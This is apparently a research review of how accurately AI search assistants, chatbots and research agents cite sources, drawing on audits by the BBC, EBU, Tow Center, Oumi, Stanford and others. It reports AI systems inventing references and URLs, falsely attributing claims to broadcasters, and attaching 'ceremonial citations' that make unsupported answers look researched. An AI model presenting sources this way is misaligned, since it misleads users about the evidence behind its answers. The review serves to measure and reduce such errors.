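Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers and reported in *The Lancet* that 1 in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The company GPTZero found 100 invented references in more than fifty of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to *Hallucination Detector* (2026).

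Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of invented references without judging individual ones. They measured the share of references in four large archives that matched no known work, then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT. By this method, the archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Estimates of the number of invented references vary widely by method. For PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit confirmed 4,046 in the same archive's open-access papers over more than three years. The gap is partly because the audit counted only references individually shown to be fabricated, while the estimate includes every unexplained rise in unmatched titles. Both methods show that the numbers grew quickly.

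This growth is compatible with falling error rates in the models, because three factors determine the published rate:

invented share of published references = share written by AI × share of those invented × share of inventions that no one removes

Suppose AI writes 0.5 percent of references and invents 40 percent of those, and authors and reviewers miss half of the invented ones. Then 0.1 percent of published references are invented. If the share AI invents halves to 20 percent but AI writes 3 percent of references, the published share triples to 0.3 percent.

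The evidence suggests that AI use grew and that checking is weak. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI writing. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions, where 85 percent of the invented references remained. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers admitted to copying references without checking them.

Published counts also lag behind the models. A paper published in early 2026 was probably written with a model from 2025 or earlier, so any benefit from GPT-5.5's lower rate could appear only in later counts.

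## Do AI search assistants link to pages that support their answers?

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines. The cited pages fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence beside them.

Later audits used different questions and definitions, so their results can't be added to that series, but they suggest that poorly supported answers are still common. News answers from four popular assistants had fewer serious problems in mid-2025 than in late 2024. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, but the pages they linked to supported them less often.

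### Tracing a passage to its article

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could trace a passage to the news article it came from. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results a month later as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They then checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right.

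The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results, yet the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37 percent for Perplexity and 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

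Many links didn't work. Grok 3's answers included 154 links to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers cited invented or broken URLs. Grok often identified the right article but still gave a bad link for it.

These results are a weak guide to how often links support ordinary answers, because few people paste in a passage and ask where it came from. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they warned that a second run would probably give different answers.

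### News questions in 2024 and 2025

The BBC's audit is more useful for measuring change because the BBC later repeated much of it. In December 2024, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. Journalists who knew the subjects graded the answers, according to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*. They found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers and at least some issues in 91 percent, as Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reported.

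The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC for a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions, such as where Elon Musk comes from and how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The broadcasters collected the answers in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists graded 2,709 of them. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

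The journalists rated each answer on five criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and context. On each one, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues. These are the shares of answers with at least one significant issue:

| Assistant | Significant issue of any kind | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
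| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

A sourcing issue could be a link to a page that doesn't contain the claim, an answer with no links, or an attribution too vague to check, so the 31 percent isn't an error rate for citations. The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presents the 45 percent as the rate of misrepresentation, which is too broad because the figure includes correct answers with missing links. Twenty percent of the answers had significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations.

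The individual cases show how differently a link can fail:

- ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed list of China's exports, but neither cited page contained many of the figures.
- Copilot told a Dutch user that Francis was the current pope, then gave the date of Francis's death, citing the same Wikipedia page for both.
- Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, so the claim may well have been faithful to the page, but it was almost 20 years out of date.
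- Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not.
- Several assistants invented addresses on broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed them would think it had quietly removed articles.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look researched but don't support anything in it. They are harder to notice than broken links because they lead to real pages, often on the right subject.

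### Did the assistants improve?

The second study covered many more languages and broadcasters than the first, so its 45 percent should not be compared with the first study's 51 percent. A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's own answers, 362 from the first round and 237 from the second. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error on each change, calculated from those sample sizes.

| Type of significant issue | December 2024 | May and June 2025 | Margin |
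|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | ±8 points |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | ±7 points |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | ±6 points |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% | ±4 points |

The overall 14-point fall is too large to be sampling error, but the 6-point fall in accuracy problems could be. The number of BBC answers with no link to a specific page also fell, from 25 in the first round to one in the second. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 percent, while Gemini's stayed at about 47 percent.

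Some of the improvement may come from changes to the questions between rounds. In the wider study, the share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9 percent for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48 percent for one about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, so a slightly easier set of questions could lower the overall rate by several points.

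The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. If paid versions are better, the assistants improved by more than 14 points. But the Tow Center's results for Perplexity and Grok suggest that paid versions can make more errors, so it isn't clear whether the switch made the improvement look smaller or larger than it was.

No 2026 round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results at a UN meeting on AI governance, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The series therefore has two data points, both from before the release of GPT-5.

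### Why Gemini's result was so bad

Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate. Its accuracy was similar to that of the other assistants, as all four had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of their answers. EBU and BBC found no link to any specific page in 42 percent of Gemini's answers, which left readers without a direct way to check them. In 54 percent, Gemini made an incorrect or uncheckable statement about where its information came from, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link or with a link to another outlet. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers.

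For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News but listed five sources, none of them from CBC. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the study suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming CBC without finding a CBC article. If so, the 72 percent partly reflects this unusual instruction, and people who ask plain questions might see fewer false attributions. The instruction doesn't explain the missing links as well.

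The Gemini assistant used the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, which scored better than most of its rivals on Google's FACTS test of answers from supplied documents. Misreading of sources is therefore a less likely cause. The search system, Google's instructions to the model, and the rules for displaying links are more plausible causes.

Gemini also had a large effect on the overall rate. The other three assistants averaged 34 percent for issues of any kind and 18 percent for sourcing issues. If Google had brought Gemini's links up to their standard, the overall rate could have fallen by about ten points without any change in any model's knowledge.

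### Google's AI Overviews

The clearest evidence that answers can become more accurate but less well supported comes from Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models. At the request of the New York Times, it tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3.

Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, expanded the AI Overview, saved its text and followed its links. Many of these links open a page at a particular passage, and Oumi collected those passages. It excluded overviews that had any other kind of link or a passage it could not find.

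A general model then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly. Oumi's own judge model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in the overview against the passages, page titles and addresses. An overview counted as fully supported only if all its claims passed. For example, an overview that correctly answers a question about a scientist's year of birth and adds an unsupported remark about her school would count as correct but not fully supported.

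Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent between the two rounds. But among the correct overviews, the share without full support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. Multiplying gives the share that were both correct and fully supported:

October 2025: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.54

February 2026: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.40

| Result | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
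| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

Oumi gives 39 percent for the top right-hand figure, which matches this calculation apart from rounding or small differences in the sample. Between October and February, the risk of a wrong answer fell by two-fifths, which helped people who read only the overview. But the share of all overviews that a reader could fully confirm from the links dropped from about half to two-fifths.

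The passages supported 67 percent of the claims in the Gemini 3 overviews. Oumi calls the other third hallucinated, by which it means unsupported, though some of those claims are probably true.

Longer overviews could explain part of the decline, as longer summaries could on Vectara's new test. If each claim independently had an 80 percent chance of being supported, going from two claims to four would cut the share of fully supported overviews from 64 to 41 percent. The actual share among correct overviews fell by a similar amount, from 63 to 44 percent. A per-claim figure for Gemini 2, comparable to the 67 percent for Gemini 3, would show whether individual claims had become less likely to be supported or overviews just contained more of them.

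### Do Google's objections matter?

A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA's questions are unlike what people normally search for, and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own selection of about a quarter of the questions, with checked answers.

Because the test questions were unusual, the share of overviews supported by their sources may be much higher or lower than 40 percent for everyday searches, such as those for a recipe or a train strike. The choice of questions matters less for the change over time, because Oumi used the same queries in both rounds. Still, the decline was measured on difficult factual questions, and support for Google's answers to everyday searches could have changed differently.

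Wrong reference answers can't explain the decline either. They affect only the accuracy figures, because whether a passage supports a claim doesn't depend on SimpleQA's answers. Even if every overview marked wrong in February was right and fully supported, the joint figure would rise by 9 points to 49 percent, still below October's 54. Oumi adds that Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on the two question sets. Oumi could settle the question by recalculating both rounds on the verified quarter, without running new searches.

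A more serious problem, which Oumi itself lists, is that Google doesn't disclose what text it gives to Gemini, so Oumi had to assume that the model saw only the linked passages, titles and addresses. The judge would reject a claim if its support was further down the same page, although a reader who scrolled down would find it. If Google began linking to shorter passages when it introduced Gemini 3, or stopped listing some of the pages it used, measured support would fall even if the model was just as faithful to what it had read. Judging the saved overviews against whole pages would test this.

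Errors by the judge seem a less likely cause. Oumi checked 25 accurate overviews by hand and reported no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. Since 3 percent of 25 is less than one overview, these rates presumably count claims. The sample is small, and Oumi has a commercial interest in its judge looking good. But to produce a false 14-point decline, the judge would have to be much stricter with Gemini 3's writing than with Gemini 2's.

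Google's own FACTS tests show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro made far fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on search questions but scored 5 points lower on keeping to a supplied document. This only partly confirms the decline in support, because 5 points is much less than 14 and AI Overviews may use a different version of Gemini. The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### News audits in 2026

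Accuracy on news questions looks much better in 2026 when the questions are narrow. Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested six chatbots over two weeks in February for Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Each day they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions based on that day's reports from six regional BBC services, and they collected 12,600 answers in total. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly and Grok 4 95.0 percent. Accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

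Suzgun and Zou found that a chatbot that retrieved a correct source almost always took the right answer from it. Picking out one figure from a news report is easy for current models. The result is compatible with Oumi's finding that a third of claims lack support, because Oumi also checked everything the model wrote around the answer, where many of the unsupported claims could be.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026) covers broader questions about politics, the economy and everyday life. The company, which evaluates AI models, put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and used AI judges to grade 12,542 answers. The judges agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. About 30 percent of the answers had at least one factual error. Nearly 36 percent of answers about elections did, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

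| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% |
| Gemini | 25% |
| Claude | 41% |
| Grok | 43% |

Claude had the highest average score for the quality of its sources, but more than four in ten of its answers contained errors. In one, it attributed two quotes to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although the NPR report had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. A link to a reputable source is therefore weak evidence that the sentence beside it is correct. Forum AI describes the trend as encouraging but gives no earlier figures.

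NewsGuard regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false stories circulating online. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 tools did so just over 28 percent of the time in January. In the August 2025 round, according to The Decoder, rates ranged from 10 percent for Claude to 56.67 percent for Inflection's model. Perplexity had debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Every rate in the August 2025 round is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each is probably based on 30 answers, which gives a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. The audit doesn't check links, so a chatbot that accurately reports what a propaganda site says would fail even though its answer is faithful to its source.

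### Asking the same question every day

Almost all of these audits asked each question once per assistant, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

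Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. Some answers also attributed claims to sources more clearly than others. In a handful of cases, chatbots gave materially different answers to the same question on different days, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

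An audit that tests a question only once will usually miss this kind of failure. A chatbot that answers a question correctly on nine days out of ten would probably pass a single test, but if asked every day for ten weeks, it would be wrong about seven times.

Asking the same 22 questions every day produced 70 answers to each, or 1,540 per chatbot, but these answers are not independent tests. If a chatbot misunderstands one question every time, that question adds 4.5 percentage points to its error rate. A different set of 22 questions could easily produce a different ranking.

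An answer can also change because models generate text partly at random, because search results change from day to day, or because companies update their products. For a question about a death toll, the correct answer may change as well. Asking the same question several times within an hour, and again the next day, would help separate random variation from the other causes. If the answers differ as much within the hour as between days, new information on the web is probably not the cause.

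Publishing a correct page doesn't always stop AI assistants from giving misinformation, because they also have to find the page and use it instead of pages that repeat the falsehood. In a separate analysis published on 28 August, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims.

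### How a product can change without a new model

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both BBC rounds. Its rate of significant sourcing problems fell to between 10 and 15 percent, but its accuracy did not improve. Better searching or better display of links would produce this pattern. However, the model may not have been identical in both rounds, because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name and the BBC switched from a business version of ChatGPT to the free one.

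The search index, the stored copy of the web that a search engine looks through, directly affects accuracy. In the Stanford audit, more than 70 percent of wrong answers came from failing to find a relevant page or relying on a page about something slightly different. One question was based on a BBC Hindi article that put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. Its answer matched the page it found but not the article. Adding more Hindi news to the index could correct such errors without changing the model.

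Licences and blocks also determine which pages an assistant can use. *Revealed* (January 2026), by the British think tank IPPR, covered 100 news queries and more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from using its work, but Perplexity cited it in 36 percent of its answers and Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5 percent. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58 percent of its answers.

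Gemini and AI Overviews both come from Google and use models from the same family, so a difference in models can't account for one citing the BBC so often and the other not at all. The likely reason is that publishers can block Gemini and still appear in ordinary Google search, as CJR explains. Stanford's figures vary just as widely. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, even though every question came from a BBC report.

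A new licence or block can therefore change an audit's results overnight. The BBC gave the assistants access to its website for its first study. Repeating the test while a block was in force would partly measure how well each assistant answers without the article it needs. But permission to use an article doesn't guarantee a good citation. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to Hearst, which has a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts in the Tow Center's test and gave no link for it.

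An assistant's citation accuracy can depend on which links it displays, even when the text of its answer stays the same. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three of them. The rest included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. If the three pages it used all supported the answer, its citation accuracy would be 33 percent counting every listed page, and 100 percent if the six unused pages were hidden.

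An auditor could separate these causes by saving the pages an assistant retrieved and giving them to both the old and new models. If the new model still made more unsupported claims, the model would be the cause. If the difference disappeared, the cause would be the search system or the way the product displays its links. Outsiders can't run this test on AI Overviews unless Google discloses the text it gives to Gemini.

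## How accurate are the citations in long research reports and long conversations?

Research agents usually link to real pages on the right subject, but those pages often don't support the claims beside the links. In a May 2026 test of eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, the linked pages supported 77 percent of cited claims for the best model and 39 to 69 percent for the others. Checking each claim against its source before delivering the report removes many of these errors. It isn't yet clear whether newer agents cite more accurately than older ones.

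### Where a claim comes loose from its source

A research agent breaks a request into smaller questions, runs many searches, takes notes and writes a long report with citations. Often several language models share the work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source agents that divide it roughly like this:

1. A planner outlines the report.
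2. A searcher copies or summarizes passages from the pages that a search engine returns.
3. A researcher combines those passages into notes with citations.
4. An orchestrator, the model in charge, turns the notes into the final report.

A report on the Eiffel Tower could go wrong at any of these steps. The plan might call for a section on the builder's birthplace, which none of the pages mention. The searcher might copy "for 20 years" without the words that tie it to the permit. The researcher might add the tower's height from memory. The orchestrator might write that the tower opened in 1889 under a 20-year permit, but cite only the page that gives the opening date. Later steps mostly work from notes instead of the original pages, so an early mistake can reach the report with its citation still attached.

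Hirsch and colleagues compared what each step produced with what it had received. In Nvidia's agent, AI-Q, they found mistakes in 4 percent of passages copied from a single page, 62 percent of sentences summarizing several pages, 71 percent of sentences in the researcher's notes, and 31 percent of the orchestrator's sentences. AI-Q uses a much weaker model for its notes than for its final report, so these rates partly reflect the models, not just the difficulty of each step.

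About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were claims that the source material didn't support, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every step, unsupported claims made up 95 percent of the errors. Citation coverage was 59 percent for AI-Q and 7 percent for TrajectoryKit.

Strong models also leave out citations when the evidence is spread over several documents. Buchmann and Gurevych (*Citation Failure*, 2025) gave models 20 documents per question and looked only at correct answers. GPT-5.2 always cited the right document when one was enough, but when it had to chain facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, it cited 87 percent of the paragraphs it needed. Its citations therefore sometimes gave readers only part of the evidence for a correct answer.

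### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports using web search. A program split each report into sentences and matched them to their links. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it. Each pair of sentence and link then went through three tests:

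- **Link works:** the page opens.
- **Relevant content:** a judge model finds that the page covers the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact check:** a judge model finds that the page supports the facts in the sentence. Contradicted, missing and uncertain facts all fail.

These are the results for the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models:

| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
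|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
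| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |

The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations. The best of them, OSS-120B, produced one for 40 percent of queries.

The fact-check scores may be too low. The judge checks one link at a time, so it fails links that support a sentence only in combination. The program may also apply a link to earlier sentences that the link was not meant to support. For the relevance test, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters. If the fact-check judge was given the same shortened text, it would have missed any support further down the page.

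In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team, from the accounting firm PwC, later tested how well judge models do this job. They gave eight judges 624 pairs of claims and citations, after deliberately corrupting about 60 percent of the claims. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. A judge would score 0.75, for example, if a quarter of the claims it passed were unsupported and it also failed a quarter of the supported ones. Only 18 percent of the claims had support, which makes a high F1 harder to reach than on ordinary reports. But the judges also differed in strictness, so using a different judge could have raised or lowered every score in the table.

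### Do more citations mean lower accuracy?

Onweller and colleagues argue that models face a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. OpenAI's models cited the most and scored 39 to 59 percent on the fact check, while Anthropic's were more selective and scored 52 to 77 percent. The researchers suggest that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to mix them up.

A comparison between companies is weak evidence for this, because their models also differ in training, search behavior and writing style. Scores for Anthropic's models vary by 25 points, more than the gap between the two companies. The scoring rule alone could also produce the pattern. If OpenAI's models attach several links to each sentence, they will have more citations and fail more single-link checks, even if their claims are just as well supported.

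A study of broken links found mixed results for research agents. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent gave 113 links per query and invented 13.3 percent of them, compared with 4.8 percent for the same model with ordinary search. But OpenAI's research agent gave 41 links per query and invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI models with ordinary search.

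The best evidence for the trade-off comes from a second experiment by Onweller and colleagues, in which they varied how many times the same model could use its search tools. As the number of uses rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

The published percentages suggest small samples. Claude's results at ten uses match 29 supported claims out of 39. GPT-5.4's fall is far too large to be chance, but the exact size of Claude's is uncertain. The cause is also unclear, because a report based on two searches may contain a few easy claims, while one based on 150 may contain many specific claims that are harder to get right. A tester could separate the effect of the number of citations from that of the amount of searching by giving a model a fixed set of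 pages and asking for reports with 10, 20 and 40 citations.

### Errors in long conversations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions. In the first three fields, the model being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim failed if its reference was wrong in any detail or the source didn't fully support it. In programming, a whole answer failed if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

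The published averages combine these two kinds of rate. The table separates them, with a simple average for the three fields that require citations:

| Model | Failed claims, three cited fields | Failed answers, programming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 89.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.9% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 45.7% | 15.8% |
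| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.2% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 30.6% | 29.0% |

Larger models failed less often than smaller ones from the same family, and GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5. The rates are high partly because the questions concern obscure details and most of the models had to cite from memory. A failed claim may still be true if another source supports it.

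On questions about research papers, web search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 28 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2 thinking and from 39 to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell much less for GPT, from 74 to 52 percent, than for Claude, from 84 to 30 percent. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files, the main format for many papers, and that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT cited more papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read in full. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was about 2 percentage points higher with search than without it.

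In the three cited fields, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. One reason is that a model's earlier answers become part of its input. On research questions, 4 to 20 percent of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later, depending on the model. GPT-5 repeated 16 of its 299 wrong references, while the newer GPT-5.2 made fewer, 166, but repeated 34 of them.

Asking for changes to a finished report can also make its citations less accurate. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the share of cited claims that the sources supported, before and after a revision. For OpenAI's o4-mini research agent, the share was 64 to 80 percent before revision on three sets of questions. It fell by 9 to 20 percentage points when a simulated user asked only for a change of format, such as adding bullet points. Users who want a different layout may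 get more accurate citations if they ask for it before the agent writes the report.

### How errors add up in a long report

Small error rates add up for citations as they do for claims. If a report has 40 citations and errors are independent, the chance that it has no errors is accuracy⁴⁰:

| Accuracy per citation | Average errors per report | Reports with no citation errors |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 9.2 | 0.003% |
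| 97% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.74% | 0.1 | 90% |

But an agent may use the same faulty note several times, which makes errors cluster. Suppose the 40 citations come from ten notes, each used four times, and each note is right with probability 0.97. The average is still 1.2 errors per report, but the share of reports with no errors rises from 30 to 74 percent (0.97¹⁰). The other 26 percent have at least four errors each.

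Clustering makes spot checks more useful. A reader who checks five of the 40 citations at random has a 12.5 percent chance of finding an error if there is only one, but a 43 percent chance of finding at least one if there are four.

It also makes tests less precise, since 40 citations from one report provide less information than 40 from separate reports. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of citations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number per report and r measures how alike citations in the same report are. With 30 reports of 33 citations each and r = 0.1, the divisor is 4.2, so the 990 citations count as about 236 independent ones. If two models each scored near 50 percent on a sample of this size, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between them would be about 9 points instead of 4.

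### Does a checking step help?

Chen and colleagues asked agents to reflect on their reports and revise them, without telling them what was wrong. Citation support fell for all four agents that cited sources, on all three sets of questions. For Perplexity's agent, it fell by 56 to 67 points.

Checks against the sources work much better. The simplest check is whether each link opens. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for this and let them replace bad links before answering. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links flagged as bad. This check can't catch the more common error, a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

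Current models can catch many errors of that kind if they check each source separately. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The models often cited a paper as a near match when it differed from the question in several important ways. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, then checked the cited papers in a separate step, using the full text where available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong near-match claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

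If a checker did as well on ordinary citations as on those in the study, it would make a long report much more likely to have no wrong citations. Suppose a report has 40 citations, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. Without the checker, the chance that all 40 are right is 1.5 percent. On average, the checker would remove about two good citations and leave about 0.5 of the four bad ones, which raises the chance of having no wrong citations to 59 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, and ordinary claims may be harder or easier to check than those in the study.

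Checking findings during the research also helps, but the model has to process more text. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compared one agent with and without verification of its intermediate findings. On 150 questions, verification raised the share of correct answers from 57 to 73 percent and more than doubled the text the model processed. On two other sets of questions, the share rose by 10 points with about four times as much text, and by 7 points with about six times as much. Some of the gain came from extra research that the checks prompted, so using the same amount of processing for more searching might have achieved part of it.

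Changing an agent's instructions takes less effort. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information, citation coverage rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent and citation accuracy from 87.6 to 91.0 percent. The test used 50 queries and the standard errors were 2 to 4 points, so chance could explain much of both gains.

### Is there a trend yet?

No series yet shows whether research agents are becoming more accurate. The test by Onweller and colleagues includes three pairs of successive models. The fact-check score fell by 11 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and by 23 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, but rose by 7 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. The researchers drew on 130 queries, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model probably answered only 30. With a margin of about 9 points, as in the example above, only the fall for Opus is clearly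 more than chance. Opus 4.6 may also have searched more than its predecessor, which would lower its score even if it read each page just as accurately.

HalluHard found a clear improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 without web search. The two models it tested with search come from different companies, so comparing them can't show a change over time.

Results for the newest agents use other measures. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored nine research products on 40 tasks in late 2026. On evidence quality, ChatGPT with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude with Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores combine the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, so 86 doesn't mean that 86 percent of the citations are right. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose evaluations matched people's preferences on evidence 59 percent of the time, less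 often than on any other quality.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that both traces a claim from its citation to the supporting passage and checks whether the source is reliable. Even without such a benchmark, testers could start tracking citation accuracy over time by rerunning the May 2026 queries with GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They would use the same judge and search limit for old and new models, and have people check a sample of the citations.

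## Are quotations and paraphrases becoming more exact?

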